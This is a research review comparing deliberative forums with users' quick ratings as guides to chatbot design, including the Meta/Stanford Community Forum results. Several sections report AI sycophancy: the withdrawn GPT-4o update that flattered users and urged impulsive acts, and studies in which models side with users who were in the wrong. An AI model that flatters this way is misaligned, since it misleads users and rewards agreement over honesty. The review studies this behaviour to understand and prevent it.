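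Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it. For two groups that start at the same point, the researchers' model predicts that one whose statements average halfway between neutral and supportive will finish about 0.8 points higher on the ten-point scale than one whose statements average neutral. The predicted gap grows to about 1 point if both groups also score one point above average for justification, on a scale of 1 to 5. Novelty did not strengthen the link between voiced support and movement, although Goyal and colleagues warn that their measure may have been too crude to detect an effect.

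"Justification" is too strong a term for what GPT-4 rated, which was whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. A vivid story about one unlucky neighbour could therefore score higher than a careful general argument. The result may show that stories persuade people, which would support deliberation less than if reasons persuaded them.

GPT-4o's ratings of support were about as reliable as a person's. Four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements for comparison, and all four agreed on only 15. GPT-4o's labels were usually as close to the students' shared view as any one student's were.

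This part of the research is correlational, and the event had no control group. Some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing, so that what they said in the discussion reflected the change instead of causing it. To check, the researchers looked at people who said nothing about a given proposal, on average 28 percent of each group. Their opinions also moved in the direction of what the others said, though less strongly. This makes it more plausible that listening changes minds, but the researchers did not control who said what, and something else about a group could have influenced both what was said and what its silent members thought.

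### When talk makes people more extreme

If listening changes minds, a group can also mislead its members. Sunstein (2009) warns about group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in their existing views after talking to each other. They hear more arguments for the side the group favours, spend their time discussing facts they all know, and want to be seen as good members of the group.

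He and two colleagues tested this in Colorado in 2005 and reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007). In the study, 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They talked only with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects, and the conservatives became more conservative.

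In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that people were not just keeping up appearances in front of their neighbours. The private questionnaire in a deliberative poll is therefore not enough to prevent polarisation.

Unlike the Colorado experiment, deliberative polls put people of different views in the same room. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined the 21 polls whose average shifts appeared in the last section, which gave them 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue. The group's average moved toward the end of the scale it was already closer to in 45 percent of cases. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60 percent of cases, but usually only a little.

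Part of the apparent moderation could be chance, since a group whose first answers happened to be extreme will tend to give milder ones later, and the researchers did not subtract a control group's change. Fishkin, a co-author, also has a stake in the method. Even so, if mixed groups polarised in anything like the way the Colorado groups did, the polarisation should be easy to see across so many cases.

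*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports a large experiment in which people discussed American fiscal policy in randomly assigned groups. The random assignment let the researchers see how a group's make-up affected its members. The researchers found that people persuaded one another without the drift to extremes that Sunstein's account predicts.

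*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies of group discussion, from short classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion increased polarisation in 29 of the studies and reduced it in 31. These results look less contradictory when the studies are sorted by how the researchers ran the groups.

| Kind of discussion | Studies | More polarisation | Less polarisation | No clear effect |
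|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% | 19% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% | 27% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

These percentages count every study equally, regardless of size or quality. They also mix two meanings of polarisation, since some researchers meant a whole group moving toward one extreme and others meant two camps moving apart. The features in the table also tend to occur together. Political scientists usually study mixed, moderated groups and mostly report less polarisation, while social psychologists often study brief, unmoderated exercises and mostly report more. Caluwaerts and colleagues think journals in each field may also favour the results that the field expects. A facilitator might reduce polarisation by helping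 people listen to each other, or by accidentally revealing what the organisers hope to see.

Mixed, moderated groups still look safer. The online figures raise some mild concern about forums such as Meta's, but they come from only 14 studies, and Meta's forums had balanced briefings and live video, which many online discussions lack.

The subject probably matters as well. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models influence people's views, notes that deliberative polls can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to identity. But in deeply divided societies, according to *The ironic effect of deliberation*, even a discussion close to the ideal can make attitudes toward the other side better or worse. A rule about deleting chat history looks like a policy question, while how a chatbot should talk about religion or abortion may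 be closer to an identity issue.

### Uneven arguments and uneven voices

Mixing people does not help if one side's case is easier to make. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people. The juries systematically awarded more than their middle member had favoured before they talked. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award had an advantage over arguments for a lower one.

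A forum on chatbots could have the same problem. A story about a leaked conversation is easier to tell and remember than the case that chatbot memory leads to a thousand slightly better recipes. Participants who then turn against memory might be weighing the risk properly, or they might be responding to the better story. Unlike a jury, a deliberative poll doesn't require a joint verdict, which removes some of the pressure to go along, but the story about the leak still has the same advantage.

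In the 21 polls, Luskin and colleagues found that groups moved away from the initial views of men, the better educated and the better off slightly more often than toward them. Groups moved toward those views in 45 to 48 percent of cases, depending on which advantage the researchers considered. Critics of deliberation expect these members to have more influence because they think such people talk more and are believed more readily.

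This is good evidence against a general tilt toward privileged people's opinions. It is weaker evidence about the influence of individuals, because a forceful speaker of any background can sway a group without affecting these averages. Moderators can draw out quieter members, and the Stanford platform's queue and 45-second limit stop anyone from speaking for long at a time. But people can still choose not to join the queue. In the Shaping Our Future groups, the silent members' opinions shifted along with the speakers', but the speakers never heard the silent members' views.

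### When the briefing is slanted

The organisers may have the most influence, because they choose what everybody reads. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, gave people articles about a proposal to limit campaign spending. Some articles framed the proposal as a question of free speech and others as one of special interests, and the framing affected readers' opinions. The effect vanished when people who had read different articles discussed the proposal together, but it persisted when everyone in the group had read the same one.

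Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same booklet. If it leaves out an important argument, random mixing and a good moderator offer little protection unless a participant or an expert happens to raise it. Catching such omissions therefore falls largely to the advisory committee that checks the booklet. This safeguard is sensible, but Caluwaerts and colleagues did not test it. They recorded whether researchers gave participants information but did not compare the results with and without it, and only seven of the 80 studies clearly gave none. A direct test would give some groups a booklet approved by such a committee and others one written by an interested party, such as the company whose chatbot they were discussing.

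## What quick reactions to a chatbot record

People who rate a chatbot's answer get no briefing booklet. AI companies still collect these ratings in large numbers and use them to help decide how the next version of the chatbot will behave.

### From a click to a new version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers to many requests, and OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, so the effect of a thumbs-up depends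 on its weight relative to the other signals.

Before a launch, OpenAI also runs an A/B test in which a small number of users try the new version. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Return visits can therefore affect whether OpenAI releases a version, even if it didn't use them in training.

Users' quick reactions can influence a chatbot twice, first in training and then in testing. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the chatbot more flattering, and a test that counts ratings will then show that users like the result. The test can't detect the fault because it relies on the same reactions that caused it.

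### How choices become scores

When people choose between two answers, a preference model has to turn their choices into a score for each answer. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

**Probability that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

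Here e is a constant, about 2.72. Suppose a user shares a short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. Answer A calls the story moving and says it is ready. Answer B praises the opening but says the ending doesn't work. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and a 3-point lead for A would give about 95 percent.

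Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, training adjusts the two scores until A's is about 1 higher. The formula doesn't record why they picked A. For example, each score could be the sum of how pleasant the answer is to read and how much the person would value it after thinking it over, with neither part measured separately.

| | Pleasant now | Valued on reflection | Total score |
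|---|---|---|---|
| The story needs work: praise | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The story needs work: criticism | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The story is ready: praise | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The story is ready: criticism | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The raters choose praise 73 percent of the time in both cases. If they went only by what they would value on reflection, 38 percent would choose praise for the story that needs work and 73 percent for the one that is ready. A developer who has only the choices cannot tell the two cases apart, and collecting a million more would only make the estimate of 73 percent more precise.

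Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. A score gap of 0.2 means that about 55 percent of people prefer the flattering answer. But if the developer has the chatbot write both answers and keeps the one with the higher score, the flattering answer wins every time, even though about 45 percent of people prefer the other one.

### People who want two things at once

Time spent with a product is similarly ambiguous. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces the problem with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

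They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants. After each item, the impulsive side carries on automatically with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side, for its part, still wants more after each item with probability *q*, and once it has had enough it gets nothing from further items. Until then each item is worth *v* on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. On average, this gives:

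**Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**Benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

The first part of each formula covers the stretch that the reflective side wants, and the second covers the overrun, when the person keeps scrolling without getting anything from it. With *v* at 1.5 and *W* at 1, the formulas give these results for three versions of a product:

| Version | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
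|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |

A company that sees only the length of visits will think the two new versions are equally good. If it makes the third version even harder to stop using, visits lengthen to 7.5 items and the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that, the user's reflective side decides to stay away, so the company would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the value that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

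The company in this model wants its users to be happy but goes wrong by assuming that people do what they want to do. Not every temptation is harmful. If more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

Kleinberg and colleagues had media feeds in mind, where the next video may start by itself. A chatbot user usually has to type another question, which gives the reflective side more chances to end the session. The reflective side may also not always be right. Someone who feels guilty after joking with a chatbot for an hour may still have spent that hour well.

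In the model, a person's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a return the next day is better evidence of real benefit than a long session. But this depends on people being able to estimate what a visit does for them. Someone who overeats chips generally knows it, whereas someone who gets flattering advice may believe the advice was good and come back for more after careful thought.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

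In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, but OpenAI was more worried that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably contributed because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also says that the chatbot's memory of users makes sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe a test that removed only the ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the episode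 doesn't prove that they were the main cause.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the new version because of the positive results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

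The testers had not deliberated as a minipublic does, so this episode does not simply show that considered judgment is better than quick reactions. Their unease was a reaction too, and OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks". But they are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and spend a good deal of time with each new model. They therefore had a clear idea of how the chatbot was supposed to behave, while ordinary users rating one answer at a time had no such standard to compare it with.

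User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and spent the weekend watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version. OpenAI says that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It may also have helped that, after the full release, people could compare the praise they were getting.

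In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, it also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

### Flattering advice under test

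The GPT-4o episode has no comparison group, but a set of experiments does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

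In one of these disputes, described by the news site The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't.

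After the live conversation, people whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

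The participants nevertheless rated the quality of the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher, trusted the source more and, in the live chat, were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. This makes it harder to fix ratings by asking better questions. If a developer replaced "Did you like this answer?" with "Was this answer fair?", many flattered users would sincerely say yes.

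The earlier version also gives the chatbots' instructions. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. No participant talked to a chatbot that weighed both sides, so the ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of a chatbot that condemns them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this omission and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

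Another weakness of the live chat is that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the supportive chatbot gave them good advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery can mislead because they came with a verdict, although it was from one online community with its own norms.

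Participants also gave their ratings immediately, and each had received only one kind of advice. The experiments therefore show what a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation would record. Researchers would have to ask people again later to learn whether they still valued the advice after losing a friend because of it.

### How much the votes favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already looked for a preference for agreement in data that developers use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of paid raters' choices published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen.

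The researchers correctly predicted raters' choices for 71 percent of the pairs they had held back, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same collection. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that a response would be chosen. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

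The same researchers wrote 266 requests in which a user states a misconception. They then used the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2 to compare answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. The model rated agreement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated agreement higher 45 percent of the time. This was a tough test, because the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at agreement, while the bare corrections gave no details.

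When paid raters made similar choices, they mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the answers weren't flattering them. They had no internet access and could not always tell which answer was true. Some of the apparent preference for flattery in the votes may therefore come from not knowing which answer is true, and access to reliable information might correct it.

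Studies that count every kind of agreement have another problem, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model on three collections of human choices to judge how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Collection | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
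|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is real but modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because people vote for flattery. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which builds chatbots and might welcome that conclusion. Still, their grader seems reasonably accurate, since it matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 test examples.

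The averages do not show a worrying result for cases where users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the kind of case that Cheng and colleagues studied. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in these cases was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer. In HH-RLHF it was 3.4 points in the same direction, and in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. The HH-RLHF raters were paid to choose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a project on differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these settings put people in different roles, and that someone choosing for a study of values may judge more critically than someone choosing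 for themselves. But the collections also contain different requests and answers, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

Even votes for deserved agreement can lead to sycophancy. If users are right in most of the examples, a preference model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy also has causes unrelated to votes. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the request raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers its users could therefore flatter them more even if no one ever gave it a thumbs-up.

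All these votes came from people comparing two answers, whereas Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ratings that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave during ordinary use. An AI system searched for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one typical pattern, a user repeatedly asked the chatbot what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages word for word. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

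Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than usual. But the rate was well below normal when there were signs that users had adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't truly theirs. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This fits the idea that people praise such help when they get it and think less of it once they see the consequences. The two rates come from different conversations, though, so they don't show individual users changing their minds. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to a chatbot.

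### What reactions catch

Complaints may be easier to interpret than praise. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The chatbot may have given a cook in Germany measurements in cups, ignored the second half of a question or written a program that doesn't run. No organiser would put these faults on a forum's agenda, and participants discussing general principles would be unlikely to think of them. Some would never have used a chatbot.

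Having many conversations matters most for finding rare faults. If a chatbot makes a certain mistake in one conversation in 10,000, a forum of 1,500 people who each try it three times will probably miss it. Ten million conversations would contain about a thousand examples. Even if only a few of the users who saw the mistake complained, a developer would have something to investigate.

Users also have information that nobody else has. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula can see at once whether it works, so a quick rating in such cases is close to a measurement of quality. Kleinberg and colleagues would call this salad. The rating becomes less reliable when the user can't check the answer, when its effects take months to appear, or when they fall on someone who doesn't rate the conversation, such as the friend who never receives an apology.

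Human choices can even reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude write up to 32 answers to each request and used the Claude 2 preference model, trained partly on human choices, to pick the best. As the number of answers grew, the chatbot became less likely to change its answer to suit a user's mistaken belief and less likely to repeat a user's error. These were two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. However, two kinds increased over the full training of Claude 2.

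Tone may be the hardest thing to settle without people's reactions. A forum could easily agree that a chatbot should be warm but honest, even though its members might picture quite different replies. People who read the chatbot's actual replies can tell whether the warmth feels patronising. OpenAI found that its evaluations can miss changes in tone and style that show up in real use.

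## What the Meta Community Forums found about chatbots and agents

A thumbs-down can show a developer that a joke offended one user, but it doesn't show whether people think chatbots should be free to offend. Meta and Stanford used the October 2023 forum to ask about general rules of this kind. The 38 proposals covered where a chatbot should get its information, how human it should seem, and whether a user may have a romance with it, among other topics. Chang and colleagues published participants' average ratings before and after the weekend alongside the control group's.

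### Who came

YouGov recruited participants from panels that people join by choice. In the first interview, 5,476 people across the four countries said they were interested in a series of online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum and kept the other 1,502 as controls. Each country had its own sample and deliberated in its own language, so the event was four separate deliberative polls.

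| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout | 32% | 40% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Controls who answered both times | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Share of controls who did so | 77% | 81% | 78% | 61% | 74% |

About 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate attended, while 74 percent of the controls completed the second questionnaire. The control group therefore probably contains more people who would answer a survey twice but wouldn't spend a weekend on video calls.

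Researchers can get around this by comparing everyone they invited, including those who didn't attend, with everyone in the control group. That would have meant sending the second questionnaire to the roughly 2,400 invitees who didn't attend, but YouGov sent it only to attendees and the control group.

Before the forum, participants and controls had similar opinions in three of the countries. Their average ratings differed significantly on three of 36 questions in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about as many as chance would produce. In Germany they differed on 13. Spanish participants were also more likely than Spanish controls to have gone on to higher education, by more than 10 percentage points.

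### Hidden memory in four countries

Some of the forum's clearest changes were on the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed. Participants rated it on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| | Participants, before → after | Control group, before → after | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
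| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

American participants lowered their average rating by 0.97, while the control group, who only answered the questions twice, lowered theirs by 0.37. The net effect was about −0.60, so more than a third of the fall also occurred in the control group. In Germany, that share was about half. In Brazil, the control group's rating hardly changed, so the whole fall seems to come from the forum.

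The German and Spanish results are almost the same size, though only the Spanish one is statistically significant. That difference in significance is not evidence that deliberation turned only Spaniards against hidden memory.

These shifts changed which side was ahead in the United States and Spain. Before the forum, 44 percent of American participants favoured hidden memory and 36 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 34 percent favoured it and 52 percent opposed it. In Spain, too, more participants favoured it than opposed it before the forum, and more opposed it afterwards. In Brazil, an almost even split became a clear majority against.

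After deliberating, between 74 and 84 percent of participants in each country favoured using past conversations if the user is informed. In the United States, support was 40 points higher with notice than without it, while deliberation reduced support for use without notice by 10 points. The people who draft a forum's questions therefore have a great deal of influence over the answers.

The gap between support for memory with notice and support for memory without notice was also wider after the weekend in all four countries. In Spain, it grew from 28 to 47 points. This suggests that participants were paying attention to the difference between the proposals and not just becoming more hostile to memory in general.

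The third proposal added a right to see and delete the chat history. Its net effect was positive everywhere and statistically significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States, where it ranged from half a point to one point. By the end, between 78 and 88 percent of participants were in favour.

### Thirty net effects out of 144

Chang and colleagues list net effects for 36 questions in each of four countries, 144 in all. Thirty are statistically significant: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would pass the usual significance test by chance. The forum therefore changed some opinions, although several of the 30 may be due to chance.

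The three memory proposals account for a disproportionate share of the significant effects. Seven of their 12 net effects are significant, compared with 23 of the other 132. Four of the 144 effects pass a much stricter test, which chance alone would pass once in a thousand tries, and three of those four concern memory. The fourth is a rise in German support for chatbots that take their information mainly from the user's own national organisations.

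Most of the net effects are small. Their median size, ignoring direction, is about a quarter of a point, and only two are larger than one point.

Deliberation appears to have had a larger effect if the control groups are ignored. For example, participants' ratings of the proposal to make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed, fell significantly in all four countries, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. But ratings in the control groups also fell, and the net effect was significant only in Brazil. In the United States, participants' average ratings changed significantly on at least ten of the 36 questions, but the net effect was significant on only four.

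Subtracting the control group's change probably hid some real effects. Among Americans, support for letting users control a chatbot's predictability rose by 0.41, while the control group's support did not change. The net effect is still not statistically significant, because the control group was small and adds its own sampling error. A missing asterisk in the report's tables can therefore mean either that there was no effect or that the forum was too small to detect one.

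The tests may also err in the other direction, by making the results look more certain than they are. The participants talked in 166 small groups, according to a release on the *Science and Technology* page of CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. Chang and colleagues describe their tests as t-tests, which in their ordinary form treat each person as a separate piece of evidence. If one persuasive speaker wins over nine listeners, those nine changes of mind are not independent, but an ordinary t-test counts them as if they were.

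### What went wrong with the German comparison

The German results warrant more caution than those from the other countries. Five of Germany's eight significant net effects are on questions where participants and controls disagreed before the forum, and in all five the difference in how their ratings changed tended to close that gap. Chance could produce this pattern without any deliberation, since unusually low first ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

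Net effects can be misleading, as one German result shows. The organisers asked whether people should be able to use a chatbot to help with their relationships without the other person knowing. German participants rated this 3.16 before the forum and 3.04 after it, while the German controls' rating fell from 3.88 to 3.31. Because the controls' rating fell further, the net effect was a significant +0.45. Anyone who read only the net effects would think that deliberation had made Germans more tolerant of this secret use of chatbots, although the participants' rating fell slightly.

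The rise in German support for national sources is one of the strongest results in the forum, but it has the same weakness. The controls began 0.7 points above the participants, and their subsequent drop of about half a point accounts for roughly half of the net effect. The percentage of participants who approved rose from 42 to 51 percent, so some of the effect was probably real.

The results from Brazil are more reassuring in this respect. Participants there started out more opposed to hidden memory than the controls, and the gap grew, whereas a drift back toward ordinary ratings would have narrowed it.

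### Notice without constant reminders

Participants wanted people to know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The organisers asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot, and deliberation made participants less keen on having it do so all the time.

| After deliberation (change in points) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 27% (−2) | 12% (−8) | 6% (−15) | 19% (−15) |
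| Periodically | 22% (+3) | 35% (+9) | 43% (+14) | 37% (+9) |
| When the user first registers | 43% (+6) | 49% (+2) | 45% (+6) | 39% (+8) |
| Never | 4% (−8) | 3% (−2) | 5% (−1) | 3% (−2) |

Before the weekend, a reminder with every reply was the Americans' most popular choice, at 34 percent. Afterward, it was well behind the two milder options. Almost nobody wanted to go without any notice. Perhaps participants pictured a long conversation in which every answer begins with the same announcement, and decided it was possible to respect users without pestering them.

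The percentages describe only participants because Chang and colleagues report averages for the control group, not the share choosing each answer. Treating the four options as a scale, they found that participants moved toward fewer reminders significantly more than the control group did in Spain and the United States, but not in Brazil or Germany.

Participants attached conditions to their approval on other subjects too. Large majorities rejected chatbots that pass as human without telling the user, but between 52 and 63 percent accepted humanlike chatbots if the user is informed. Most participants also accepted chatbots that respond to a user's emotional cues, if the user knows.

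Participants were similarly selective about which sources chatbots should use. After deliberating, 30 percent of German participants supported chatbots drawing on the views of a user's national organisations regardless of those organisations' human rights records. When the proposal excluded views that conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups, 70 percent supported it.

Around three quarters of participants in every country wanted informational chatbots to be consistent and predictable. They were split on whether chatbots meant for amusement should prefer unpredictable, edgy replies, with 48 to 56 percent in favor. At least 69 percent wanted users to control the level of predictability. A thumbs-up for an edgy answer would be hard to interpret without knowing which kind of chatbot the user thought they were using.

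### Friendly companions

Participants' views on romance with chatbots hardly changed. Before deliberating, 68 to 78 percent of participants in each country thought developers should train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, and afterwards 73 to 78 percent did. The only significant net effect was in Germany, where support weakened slightly from a very high level, but this is one of the questions on which the two German groups already differed before deliberation.

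Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives a weekend of counterarguments is a considered judgment too. On companionship, the organisers learned that the majority view was not just a first impression. But a company that had skipped the forum and used the first questionnaire would have reached the same decision.

Answers to the other two proposals relevant to romance are harder to reconcile. By the end of the forum, only 38 percent of Brazilians favoured letting informed users do as they like with chatbots, "including romantic relationships". Yet 64 percent favoured letting users interact with chatbots in any legal way they like, whether or not they are informed. The second proposal is broader and has weaker safeguards, but it doesn't mention romance.

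Since 78 percent of Brazilians also wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, at least 42 percent must have supported both that limit and the freedom to use chatbots in any lawful way. They may have believed that adults should be free to do what they want, but not wanted companies to build chatbots that act as romantic partners. They may also have agreed because a phrase such as "within legal bounds" was reassuring, and had little time to notice the conflict while discussing 38 proposals over a weekend.

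Deliberation also left disagreements within countries that national totals don't show. About 60 percent of German men, but only about 35 percent of German women, thought that chatbots should be able to give offensive answers in the situations the organisers described, and the gap barely narrowed. Before the forum, Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more willing than older Americans to let people use chatbots for romance, for any lawful purpose or for help with human relationships, and they remained more permissive afterwards.

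People who had already used a chatbot were more permissive than those who had not. In the United States, the difference was 20 to 30 points on some questions about relationships, and it shrank slightly over the weekend. Clicks come only from people who use chatbots, so they leave out the less permissive group.

Some of the subgroup results rest on very few people. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable information chatbots than other Spaniards were, but this group was only four people, about 1 percent of the Spanish sample.

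### Countries moving in opposite directions

After deliberation, opinion in all four countries moved the same way on hidden memory. But Brazil and Spain moved in opposite directions on whether a chatbot should give the perspective of international organisations even when it conflicts with local views, and both changes were significant compared with the control groups. This suggests that deliberation doesn't push people toward one set of views about technology.

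Brazilian support fell from 70 to 62 percent and Spanish support rose from 47 to 55 percent, so the gap between the two countries narrowed from 23 points to 7. Participants in the two countries never met, so they cannot have persuaded each other. They may have been weighing similar arguments from different starting points.

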